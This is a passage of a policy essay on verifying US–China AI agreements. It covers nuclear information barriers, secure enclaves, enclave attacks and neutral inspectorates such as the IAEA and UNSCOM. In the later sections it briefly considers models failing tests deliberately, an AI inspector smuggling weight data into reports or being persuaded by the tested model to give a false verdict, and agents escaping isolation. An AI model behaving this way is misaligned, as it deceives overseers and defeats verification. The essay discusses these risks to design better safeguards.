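*The Trilateral Initiative*, a later account by Shea, says the device would check for plutonium, for at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (as in American and Russian weapons), and for a total mass above an agreed minimum. If the minimum were 2 kilograms, a figure invented for illustration, a container with 4 kilograms and a ratio of 16 would pass all three checks. So would one with 3 kilograms and a ratio of 12, and the inspector could not tell them apart.

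This protected the host, but it left the inspectors relying on the device. The host country had to build the instrument and certify that it leaked nothing, and a dishonest host could have wired it to show a pass every time. The inspectors planned to check it with some plutonium samples that should pass and others that should fail. In 2001 Shea still called authentication, which meant confirming that the instrument gave true results, the IAEA's most challenging task.

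The parties also settled for showing that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, wherever it came from. Asking inspectors to confirm that an object was a warhead of a particular model raised far greater security concerns.

In 2002 the project's working group reported that it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent such inspections. But the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors, and the project ended that year without an agreement to use the device. Scientists kept working on the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

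### Designing the device together

Britain and Norway tried to solve the authentication problem by jointly designing an information barrier, so that neither had to trust a device the other had made alone. They tested two prototypes in June 2009 at a mock dismantling facility in Norway. The UK government (2010) called this the first field test of the technology their project had developed.

The two countries swapped roles for the exercise. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear state called Torland, and British officials played inspectors from a non-nuclear state called Luvania. This put no real warhead at risk and gave each country some experience of the other's concerns. Hoibraten (2011) calls the project the first collaboration between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state on verifying the dismantlement of warheads. The two countries began with a single warhead because they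 considered that the easiest task.

Britain and Norway are allies, so the exercises could not show whether rivals would trust a device they had designed together. The United States and Britain are close allies too, but FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that their own dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily the participants' confidence in the process could be disrupted.

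### Comparing two warheads without seeing either

Any large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass a check like the Trilateral one, even if the host had kept the real warhead. Comparing the object with a genuine warhead would be much more convincing, but that warhead's measurements are secret.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to make the comparison. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors on the far side count how many get through at each point. These counts alone would form an image that reveals the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with some counts beforehand, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector up to the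 same agreed total.

Here is an example with three detectors and an agreed total of 1,000. The numbers are invented.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the host loads in secret | 700 | 300 | 550 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead | 300 | 700 | 450 |
| **What the inspector reads** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Neutrons through a fake | 400 | 700 | 450 |
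| **What the inspector reads** | **1,100** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees a neutron count of 1,000 at every point and learns nothing about its shape. The fake lets too many neutrons through at one point, so the count there is above 1,000 and the inspector can tell it is fake.

The host might try to cheat by loading 600 counts into detector A instead of 700, so that the fake also reads 1,000. To stop this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, one for the object under test and one for a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which. Half the time, the doctored set ends up behind the genuine warhead and detector A reads 900. If they repeat the procedure n times with new detectors, the chance of catching the host is

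1 − (1/2)^n,

or about 97% after five rounds.

Real counts also vary by chance. A total of 1,000 typically varies by about √1,000, or 32, so the inspector could notice a difference of 100 but would need more neutrons to detect a much smaller one. The host also has to add the right amount of random variation to the loaded counts, because otherwise the size of the variation could reveal something about the image.

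In 2016 Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico demonstrated the method physically, using patterns of small aluminum and steel cubes instead of warheads. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them. The detectors needed no electronics, which made it harder to hide a means of cheating inside them.

A computer can easily check whether two AI models are identical by calculating a short fingerprint of each file and comparing the two. But to check whether a model crosses a red line, testers have to find out what it can do. Comparing it with a reference model can't show that, so an information barrier for AI has to run the model.

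### A sealed test, step by step

The best-developed barrier for AI is the secure enclave, a protected part of a processor meant to keep data and code hidden even from the machine's operator. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer and a tester can use one.

The two sides first agree on a test and on which software will run. The developer can supply a mock version of the model, with the same inputs and outputs but none of the secrets, so the tester can write and debug its code. One side then starts the enclave on a rented or owned computer. That side can switch the machine off but should have no other special power over it.

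Before either side sends anything secret, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a key derived from secret numbers burned into the chip at the factory. This signed statement is called an attestation. Both sides compare the fingerprint with the one they expect. If someone has added a line of code that copies the questions to a hidden folder, the fingerprints will not match.

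The developer now sends the weights and the tester sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt them. Both sides approve the code, and the enclave runs the test. It sends only the result they agreed on, such as a single score, to the agreed recipients, then shuts down and erases what it held.

A developer may also want to keep the code that runs its model secret, but the tester needs to know that this code will not copy the questions out. Trask and colleagues solve this by hiding the order of the steps but restricting each step to a list of basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data anywhere.

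### What the pilots have run

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this kind of test, ran a trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AISI. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of a secret model, and five rows of data in place of AISI's secret questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the session took 28 minutes, of which transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest agreeing on the code, even though they were all on the same call.

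In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran three benchmarks on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. They used ordinary processors instead of AI chips and compressed the model to make it fit. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. At the enclave's rate, a single attempt at AISI's simulated network, capped at 100 million tokens, could take 20 months.

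But the enclave caused little of that delay. On the same number of processor cores without an enclave, the model produced 2.04 tokens per second, 11% more. Compression may be a bigger problem for a treaty, because a host could use it to make its model look less capable than it is. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the graphics chip, though part of the gap came from other differences in the set-up.

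Later tests used chips with enclaves built for AI. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, running on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. The enclave slowed the model by about 7% in ordinary use and by about 33% when the testers used tools to read its internal activations. These tools make the processor send the AI chips far more separate instructions, and the encryption slows each exchange. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave services, so the real slowdown may be higher than they report, but a treaty test could tolerate somewhat more than 33%.

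This test matters because it covered deeper access than asking a model questions and reading its answers. A tester could look for signs of deception in a model's activations without taking a copy of them, provided that the agreed software released only the conclusion.

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test to protect a secret model from a tester with secret questions, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Outsiders tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's smaller commercial models, on a single NVIDIA H100. One set of questions, on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

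| Pilot | Model | Weights | Slowdown from the enclave | Real secrets on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI (2024) | GPT-2 | At most 1.5 billion | Not measured | No |
| Schnabl and colleagues (2025) | Llama 3.1, compressed | 8 billion | About 10% | No |
| Pour Demain (2026) | GLM-5.1 | 744 billion | 7%, or 33% with tools to read activations | No |
| Google DeepMind and partners (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Undisclosed | Not measured | Yes |

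The Google test was less sealed than the ideal version. Much more than a score left the enclave, because staff of AVERI, a research institute that took part, decrypted and read the model's answers to judge them. The engineers could not rebuild Gemini entirely from public components, so AVERI knowingly accepted some code it could not inspect. Google also owned the cloud and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. This arrangement was reasonable for a friendly pilot, but a Chinese tester would be unlikely to let an American company own both the model and the computer and also sign and verify the attestation.

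An article in Lawfare, an online journal of law and security policy, argues that the approach in the 2024 pilot could be applied at scale today. The later pilots were fast enough to support this, at least for fixed lists of questions. The evidence is much worse on whether an enclave can keep secrets from a hostile state.

### When the owner of the machine is the adversary

Enclaves are mainly a commercial product, meant to reassure customers who rent a cloud company's computers but do not want the company to look at their data. The company has little reason to attack its customers and would lose business if they caught it doing so. In a treaty test, however, the computer might belong to a state with a strong motive to attack and a capable intelligence service.

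In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on machines with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail also worked on current machines. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes how TEE.fail works. An attacker who controls the machine's operating system attaches a small, cheap device to its memory, and after about three minutes, nobody can trust the latest protections from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA on that machine.

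The researchers could extract secret keys, in some cases including the key that signs attestations, even from fully updated machines. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker with such keys can run AI software without any enclave protection. The other side would still receive a valid signature indicating that the protection was on.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that its product is still not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and SecurityWeek reports that AMD takes the same position. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against. Either way, a treaty needs protection from physical attack, which the chipmakers do not promise.

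An enclave does not settle the dispute over whose computers to use if its owner can break it. A host that owned the machine could also run a weaker model and forge an attestation that it was the real one, and the tester would see a valid signature and a reassuring score. Testing on the host's computers therefore protects the model better but makes the result less trustworthy.

The chip's manufacturer is a further problem because, as Trask and colleagues say, the guarantee depends on the manufacturer and the cloud company not colluding. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a Chinese official would have to consider whether Washington could secretly obtain their help. Outsiders also cannot check the design themselves. Only one part of NVIDIA's system is open source, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how it works from scattered information,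 and some of the paper's explanations are informed guesses.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' enclaves, so that each side can rely on the one it trusts. The two states could then compare the results from a Chinese enclave and an American one. But this makes the secrets less safe, because an attacker needs to break only one enclave to steal them. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each of two enclaves. Its chance of being able to falsify both results falls to 0.25%, but its chance of getting the weights from at least one rises to 9.75%.

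Specialists in verification have reached similar conclusions about current chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected basic versions of sealed tests to be available soon but doubted that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues think security features built into chips could eventually provide more precise verification than any other method they studied. For now, they see unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side does not trust. States might have to replace insecure chips.

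### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. The host commits to a set of weights by publishing a kind of digital seal, which hides the weights but prevents the host from changing them later. It then runs the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the answer came from those weights. The tester can verify the proof on its own computer without learning the weights, and physically attacking the host's machine would not help the host forge it.

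The difficulty is the amount of computation these proofs require. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved a run of the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 in under 15 minutes on one chip. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (2025) proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. Schnabl and colleagues describe this kind of proof as orders of magnitude slower than an enclave.

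A rough calculation gives the scale of the slowdown. The Llama 2 run covered a text of 2,048 tokens, and a model needs about two operations per weight for each token, so the run itself took about

2 × 13 billion × 2,048 ≈ 53 trillion operations.

The chip could do that in about half a second. Fifteen minutes is 1,800 times as long.

If the same factor applied to GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's hardest network, which typically cost $168 each, proving one attack would cost about $300,000, which a government could easily afford. But this estimate assumes that the methods scale to models perhaps a hundred times larger and to much longer texts, which these experiments did not test. The proof would also take years on a single chip like the one used in the experiments, so the host would have to spread the work over thousands of chips.

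A zero-knowledge proof of this kind also protects only the host's secrets. The host runs the model, so it sees every question. The tester sees the answers unless the proof also covers the scoring and reveals only the score. This method would suit a test whose questions are not sensitive, or one where the tester is willing to use up a set of questions each time, but not a biology test whose questions are themselves dangerous.

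Like any other test, the proof covers only the model that the host presents, and enclaves have the same limitation. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, people who later use the model can check that it is the one the auditors tested. This would help with a model sold to the public, but if a state used a model in secret, nobody outside could check it.

### A room that both sides guard

If neither side can trust a computer in the other's building, they could put one in a building that both control. Scher and Thiergart call this a mutually trusted data center, one that all parties believe is secure enough not to leak what runs there. They proposed it mainly for rerunning samples of a developer's declared work to check its records, but it could also host a sealed test. Baker and colleagues say states still need to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure. A brief by the UN secretary-general's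 scientific advisers also mentions jointly operated data centers, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*.

Such a facility could be small. Pour Demain ran a model with 744 billion weights on eight chips in a single server, so a few racks would be enough to test a frontier model many times over. Guards from both countries could watch the room around the clock, much as Americans and Soviets watched each other's missile plants. Neither side could then attach a device to the memory without the other noticing. An enclave inside the room would add a second barrier in case a guard took a bribe or a camera failed.

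The two sides would also have to trust the chips when they arrived. They could buy more than they needed, pick some at random and take them apart. If a saboteur had altered 20 of 100 chips, dismantling ten would catch at least one about 90% of the time. If the saboteur had altered only one, the chance would be 10%, and a single altered chip might be enough to leak the weights. Baker and colleagues therefore want methods for comparing a scanned chip with its published design, and open designs that many experts have examined. Chipmakers would have to adopt these designs, which takes years.

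The room also needs a way to let the result out. An ordinary network cable could carry away the weights, so the host would probably insist on something narrower, such as a display that shows a single number. The owner of the weights would still have to deliver them, encrypted, to a place it did not fully control. A government that regards its best model as a military asset would have to trust whoever ran the place, and it may refuse even if engineers say the arrangement is secure. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

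The assessments differ more in tone than in substance. Harack and colleagues find that states could verify some kinds of AI agreement with existing hardware, but that others would need major investment in new equipment. Baker and colleagues find a plausible way to deal with every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could still get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They propose backing up these methods with whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary espionage, all of which states could use now. These additions would also help uncover secret models, which no sealed test can do, because a model is hard to hide from the people who built it.

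Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western authors, published the most recent assessment on November 24, 2026. They discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also consider how the United States and China could do the research in a way that both trust, the problem that Britain and Norway tackled by designing their device together. They note that the methods vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will need more research and testing. Their agreement does not commit either government, but it suggests that experts from both sides can at least discuss the same list of tools.

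Some of the testing has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes racks of H100 servers that the startup Lucid Computing has set up for attackers to practice on. A government-funded team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo is building verification hardware, so it has an interest in the field's success. Still, this work needs published failures, because university researchers carried out the 2025 attacks with cheap equipment, and verification under a treaty would have to withstand much better-funded attackers.

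### What no barrier can hide

Even an unbreakable barrier that showed only a pass or a fail would reveal something about an AI model's ability. The same barrier would hide almost everything worth hiding about a warhead, because the rival already knows that the host has nuclear weapons. A state would reveal something even if it suddenly stopped submitting its AI models.

One verdict reveals little, but a series of them can reveal a great deal. If a tester may choose a new threshold each time, it can ask whether the score is above 50%, then above 25% or 75%, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so n answers leave

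1 / 2^n

of it. Ten answers would give the score to within about a tenth of a percentage point. An agreement would therefore have to fix the threshold in advance and limit how often the tester may ask. That limit would be awkward, since a good test needs many attempts, but the barrier could run all of them inside and report only whether the total crossed the line.

A narrow result also makes mistakes harder to find. If a misconfigured tool makes a model fail every task, a tester who reads the transcripts will notice within minutes, but one who sees only a score of zero may report that the model is safe. A sealed test could catch some of these mistakes by first giving the model harmless tasks it is known to solve. But the score alone would still not show whether the model was unable to do the tasks, refused to do them, or failed deliberately.

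Finding out the most that a model can do is harder still. A skilled tester reads a failed attempt, guesses what went wrong, changes the prompt or adds a tool, and tries again. This requires a human to see the outputs, which are what the host most wants to keep secret. The nuclear barriers avoided this problem because plutonium emits neutrons on its own, and the detector only has to measure them.

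Some red lines are harder to test this way than others. In a cyber range, a program can check whether the model has retrieved the flag, so the simulated network, the attack and the scoring could all run inside the barrier. In biology, an expert usually has to judge whether a set of instructions would work. AVERI's staff read Gemini's answers for much the same reason. A rival's expert who read a working recipe for a pathogen would remember it even if the file were deleted. A sealed test may therefore suit cyberattacks better than biology, even though rivals may find it easier to agree on biology.

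Testers could do some of the exploratory work on another model. A Chinese team might refine its prompts and tools on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, where it can read everything, and then run the finished test on a closed American model inside the barrier. This would probably work best if the two models were similar. But it would likely miss abilities that only the stronger model has, which are the ones that most need testing.

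Scher and Thiergart suggest replacing the human with an AI system that both sides trust. It would question the model inside the barrier, read the answers, adapt its approach as a person would, and report only the verdict. They wrote in 2024 that this would require favorable developments in AI. The necessary skill is much closer now, since models can carry out long technical tasks on their own.

Getting both sides to trust the inspector would be harder. Each would worry that the other had trained the inspector to go easy on its models, or that the inspector might hide information about the weights in an innocent-looking report. The host's model might also persuade the inspector to return a false verdict. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also supposed to be isolated, so the two governments could not assume that the inspector and the model it was testing would behave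 as intended. They could first test the inspector on open-weight models, with humans reviewing everything it did, and have it report only a pass or a fail.

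## Neutral testers: lessons from international inspectorates and candidates for AI

Instead of testing each other's models, the United States and China could use a neutral tester that belongs to neither state and that both accept. It would examine the host's model and tell the other state only what it found. This helps only if the tester keeps the host's secrets and both states believe it has. International weapons inspectors have faced the same two demands for decades, and their record is mixed.

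### How the IAEA protects secrets

The IAEA inspects nuclear plants whose owners compete with each other, in countries that often distrust each other. Its standard agreement with a state, written in the early 1970s, obliges the agency to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not pass what it learns to other governments, except for specific information that its governing board needs. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on the state's premises instead of taking copies to Vienna.

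A host can also refuse an individual inspector, either when the IAEA proposes the person or later, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the board. Iran barred several inspectors in 2023, and the director general, Rafael Grossi, said Iran was retaliating for criticism (UN News' *Iran using UN nuclear watchdog to ‘retaliate’ against criticism* (2023)). The host of an AI test could abuse the same right. Few people are very good at drawing out what a frontier model can do, so a host that refused the best five could weaken the test without openly obstructing it.

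Before the 1990s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) generally went only to places that a state had declared. Iraq built a secret weapons program while they were visiting its declared sites. In response, the IAEA's board approved a stronger agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol. It opens more places to inspectors but allows managed access, as START did during warhead counts, so the host might cover a machine, put away documents or keep inspectors out of part of a building. The version for Austria and other EU countries also repeats the agency's duty to protect secrets.

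Managed access would suit some AI tests. A host could show a tester the model's answers and reveal its reasoning only if the tester could not otherwise tell whether the model was refusing a task or unable to do it. But the nuclear rules took six years to write after the discoveries in Iraq, and according to IAEA records, they went through several rounds of drafts and government comments in 1996 alone. At that pace, AI models would be out of use before a tester got permission to examine them.

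The IAEA's record is also of limited relevance. The United States and China are recognized nuclear-weapon states, so they choose which of their civilian sites the agency may inspect. The agency has rarely had to protect one military rival's most important secrets from another. The UN inspectors in Iraq had a task closer to this, and American intelligence used their access to spy on Iraq.

### How the United States used the inspectors in Iraq

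After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM was cheap to run because governments lent it many of its staff and much of its equipment. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that UNSCOM sent in teams of 50 to nearly 100 people through an American base in Bahrain. The inspectors attended briefings there before inspections and debriefings afterwards. Blix did not think the debriefings were a good idea.

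American intelligence used UNSCOM in at least two ways, one of which UNSCOM knew about because it had asked for help in finding out how Iraq hid its weapons. The United States installed equipment to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services, which also protected Saddam Hussein. It gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. On January 6, 1999, two American newspapers reported that the information had helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes the previous month, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

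The other operation was apparently secret from UNSCOM itself. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its office in Baghdad. The Washington Post reported on March 2, 1999, that they had also hidden antennas in the equipment to listen to Iraqi military commanders. As Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the eavesdropping had nothing to do with finding banned weapons. Butler and his predecessor both denied knowing about it. A White House spokesman would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been told, but insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

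Iraq had stopped the inspections before the revelations, banning them in August 1998 and the remaining monitoring that October. The last inspectors left just before the December air strikes. The revelations made it very hard for UNSCOM to go back. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. The Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, by Trevor Findlay, then director of the Canadian Centre for Treaty Compliance, calls this an excuse for expelling them, and it probably was. But the excuse became much more effective once American officials had confirmed part of the accusation. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, and inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

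Blix chaired the new body, UNMOVIC, which had stricter rules. Its inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments, and UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* says it tried to recruit from as many parts of the world as possible. UNMOVIC also moved its transit base from Bahrain to Cyprus. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a UN panel had recommended that intelligence flow "one-way only", from governments to the inspectors.

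Even Blix did not follow that last rule completely. He told the inquiry that his staff probably told agencies whether their tips had proved correct. He considered this reasonable, and an inspectorate that never answered would soon get fewer tips. But an intelligence agency that gets an answer learns how good its sources are. If American intelligence had a source inside a Chinese company and told a neutral AI tester that the company's model had a hidden ability, the reply "yes, we found it" would confirm that the source was reliable.

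UNMOVIC also got the right answer. In 111 days it made 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no significant stocks of banned weapons. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and a much longer American-led search afterwards found no significant stocks either. UNMOVIC had fixed most of UNSCOM's faults, but the two governments still did not believe its findings.

### Iran's charge against the IAEA

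In June 2025 Iranian media accused the IAEA of working for Israel. Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025) quotes a news agency close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards as saying captured Israeli documents showed IAEA chief Rafael Grossi carrying out Israel's orders. Another Iranian agency reported that Iran's confidential letters to the IAEA had secretly reached Israel. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after Iran International's report, and the United States joined nine days later. In July an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament accused Grossi of giving Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025).

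The published evidence was thin. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reported that the documents released so far were mostly an Israeli envoy's emails about a university panel, and that none seemed to deal directly with Grossi. Ynet is an Israeli outlet, but anyone could read the same documents. In its formal letters to the agency that month, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran accused Grossi of inaction and complicity because he had not condemned the attacks, but did not accuse him of leaking anything.

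Grossi called the accusations "lies" that November, and said that the bombed sites and much of what happened inside them were publicly known (The Jerusalem Post (2025)). His reply addresses the accusation about the sites' locations well, but the one about the scientists' names less well. It is hard to see what evidence could rebut the second accusation, because the agency cannot prove that none of its staff ever passed on a name.

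On May 31, 2025, the IAEA told member states that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analyzed highly confidential agency documents. Iran called this slanderous. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Calls on Iran to Urgently Cooperate* (2025) notes that Israel had made a similar accusation in 2022 and claimed that Iran had used the stolen papers to evade inspectors. An AI host that stole a neutral tester's questions could similarly evade the tester by training its model to fail them.

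Iran suspended cooperation after the bombing. By November 2025 the agency had made about a dozen inspections, none at the most important sites (Iran International, *UN watchdog presses Iran to restore nuclear site access*, 2025). In June 2026 Grossi said his inspectors would visit enrichment sites under an interim deal between Iran and the United States, but an Iranian diplomat said this would happen only after a final deal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In August Iran was still refusing to let inspectors into the bombed sites without a new protocol for wartime inspections (PressTV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In November Iran's atomic energy chief again accused the agency of sharing information with Iran's adversaries (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026).

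Iran would probably have kept inspectors away from bombed sites even without the accusation of leaks, but the accusation made the refusal easier to defend at home and abroad. A neutral AI tester should expect the same accusation from any host that wants to end a test, and should decide beforehand what records it could show in reply.

### What a neutral AI tester would need

Both states would have to accept the tester, and keep accepting it after an unwelcome result. The tester would have to apply the same rules to both, which can look unfair. Blix recalled complaints that the IAEA spent more time on Canada than on Libya. The agency replied that it examined every country the same way, as airport inspectors do with passengers. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can test them already. An AI tester that followed the IAEA's principle would therefore spend most of its time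 on American models, and some Americans would call that bias.

A neutral tester would also need staff who can get nearly as much out of a model as its developer can. UNSCOM had the right to go anywhere in Iraq and still took until 1995 to establish that Iraq had run a biological weapons program. An AI tester with full access but mediocre skills would miss things too. Good staff will be expensive. AI companies have offered single researchers more than UNMOVIC's annual budget in its later period, which was about $12 million.

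Weapons experts are harder for a neutral tester to hire. Judging whether a model's advice on building a nuclear bomb would work requires someone who knows how to build one. Most such people work for governments that already have the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids those governments to help others make one. A tester staffed entirely by Singaporeans or Swiss could examine cyberattacks competently but would need Americans, Chinese, Russians, Britons or French for the nuclear questions. Biology is less restricted, though its most dangerous knowledge is also better kept to a few people.

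The tester has to be secure against both American and Chinese intelligence, and against third countries. This is very hard, because the American and Chinese services are two of the best funded in the world and each would have a strong reason to spy on the tester. Most governments could not meet this requirement today.

A neutral tester needs its own computers, or at least ones that neither side installed. UNSCOM let American technicians install its camera system, which is how the antennas got there. Even a tester that bought and guarded its own machines would probably buy American chips, so Chinese officials would still want to inspect some of them. The jointly guarded data center that researchers have proposed could help, and it could be built in a neutral country.

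Finally, the tester needs legal permission from both states. The American order of June 2026 covered all foreigners, so a Swiss or Singaporean tester would have needed a license just to query Fable 5. China's draft would let foreigners query a restricted model but would require a license to send them a copy. A treaty could settle both points in advance. It should also protect the tester from its own country's courts and police. IAEA officials have immunities similar to those of diplomats, but a company has none, and a judge could order it to hand over its files.

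### Singapore and Switzerland

Singapore has good relations with both rivals. American warships use its naval base at Changi, and China is its largest trading partner. Singapore's government AI safety institute took part in Google DeepMind's sealed test of a Gemini model, using its own questions about harmful content. The institute has also written for the international network of institutes on how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone, according to UK AISI.

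Singapore is also trying to build a testing industry. In May 2026 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced a scheme to accredit private companies that test and jailbreak AI systems (Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026)). A nonprofit subsidiary of a government agency runs the scheme, which is meant for systems used in fields such as healthcare, finance and hiring (GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026)). It would therefore produce few people who can judge a cyberweapon, but it shows that the government wants this role in some form.

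Some in China are interested in working with Singapore. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, wants Chinese and American scientists to work with colleagues from Europe, Singapore and elsewhere to develop ways of proving that AI is safe (Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). Dong does not go as far as asking Singapore to test Chinese models. Washington might worry about how Singapore, which depends heavily on trade, would respond to Chinese pressure, and Beijing might worry about Singapore's military ties with the United States.

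Switzerland has a longer tradition of neutrality than Singapore and regularly hosts talks between hostile states. It has strong technical universities and a national supercomputer with about 10,000 NVIDIA chips, far more than a tester would need. But CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* does not list Switzerland among the countries with AI safety institutes, so it would start with less testing experience than Singapore.

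Swiss neutrality has also failed to guarantee trustworthy equipment. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, and rigged the machines so they could read the messages. Many customers had chosen Crypto AG partly because it was Swiss. China would be foolish to trust any tester's equipment, Swiss or otherwise, without examining it.

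Neither country has been especially close to Washington on AI. In January 2025 an American export rule left both off its list of 18 favored partners, though the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Being left off may make a neutral tester more acceptable to Beijing, but it may also make an American export license harder to get.

### A treaty body, or one of the clubs that already exist

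OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of such an agency a few weeks later. A new treaty body is the only candidate whose founding document could include all five requirements, but it is also the only one that does not exist, so it has no testers, computers or access to AI systems.

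The founders of an international testing body would have to settle who controls it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, leave open what powers an international AI institution should have, how it should make decisions and how countries should share power within it. If the body answered to the UN Security Council, either the United States or China could veto any action on its findings. If it depended on their contributions, either could cripple it by withholding funds.

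The Trump administration has also objected to the whole idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A supporter of testing could reply that an inspectorate limited to a few agreed red lines would control very little. American companies may be more open to the idea. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, and a treaty body could use such tools.

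The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers a small precedent. More than 30 countries and organizations, including China, Singapore and Switzerland, nominated experts to advise on it. The experts gave only technical feedback and did not need access to anyone's models. It is much harder to agree on who may switch off Claude's safeguards than on what the published science shows.

The international network of AI institutes has much better testers. Its members include Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, which have tested more unreleased frontier models than any other government bodies. The network has also worked on making results from different countries comparable, which a neutral tester would need. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions that have followed Britain and the United States in creating such a body. But each institute is funded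 by its own government and answers to it. China has an institute too, though it was not a founding member of the network. If CAISI's partners tested a Chinese model together, Beijing would reasonably regard the test as American and the other institutes as observers.

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference there in July 2025, warning that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies. China presents it as an open body that would help poorer countries share in the technology. That aim may be sincere and popular, but pursuing it is a different job from testing a rival's models for dangerous abilities. American officials were alarmed when a Chinese think tank asked for Mythos, so they are very unlikely to send it to an organization that China founded and hosts. Beijing has similar grounds to distrust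 the network of institutes.

### Private evaluators

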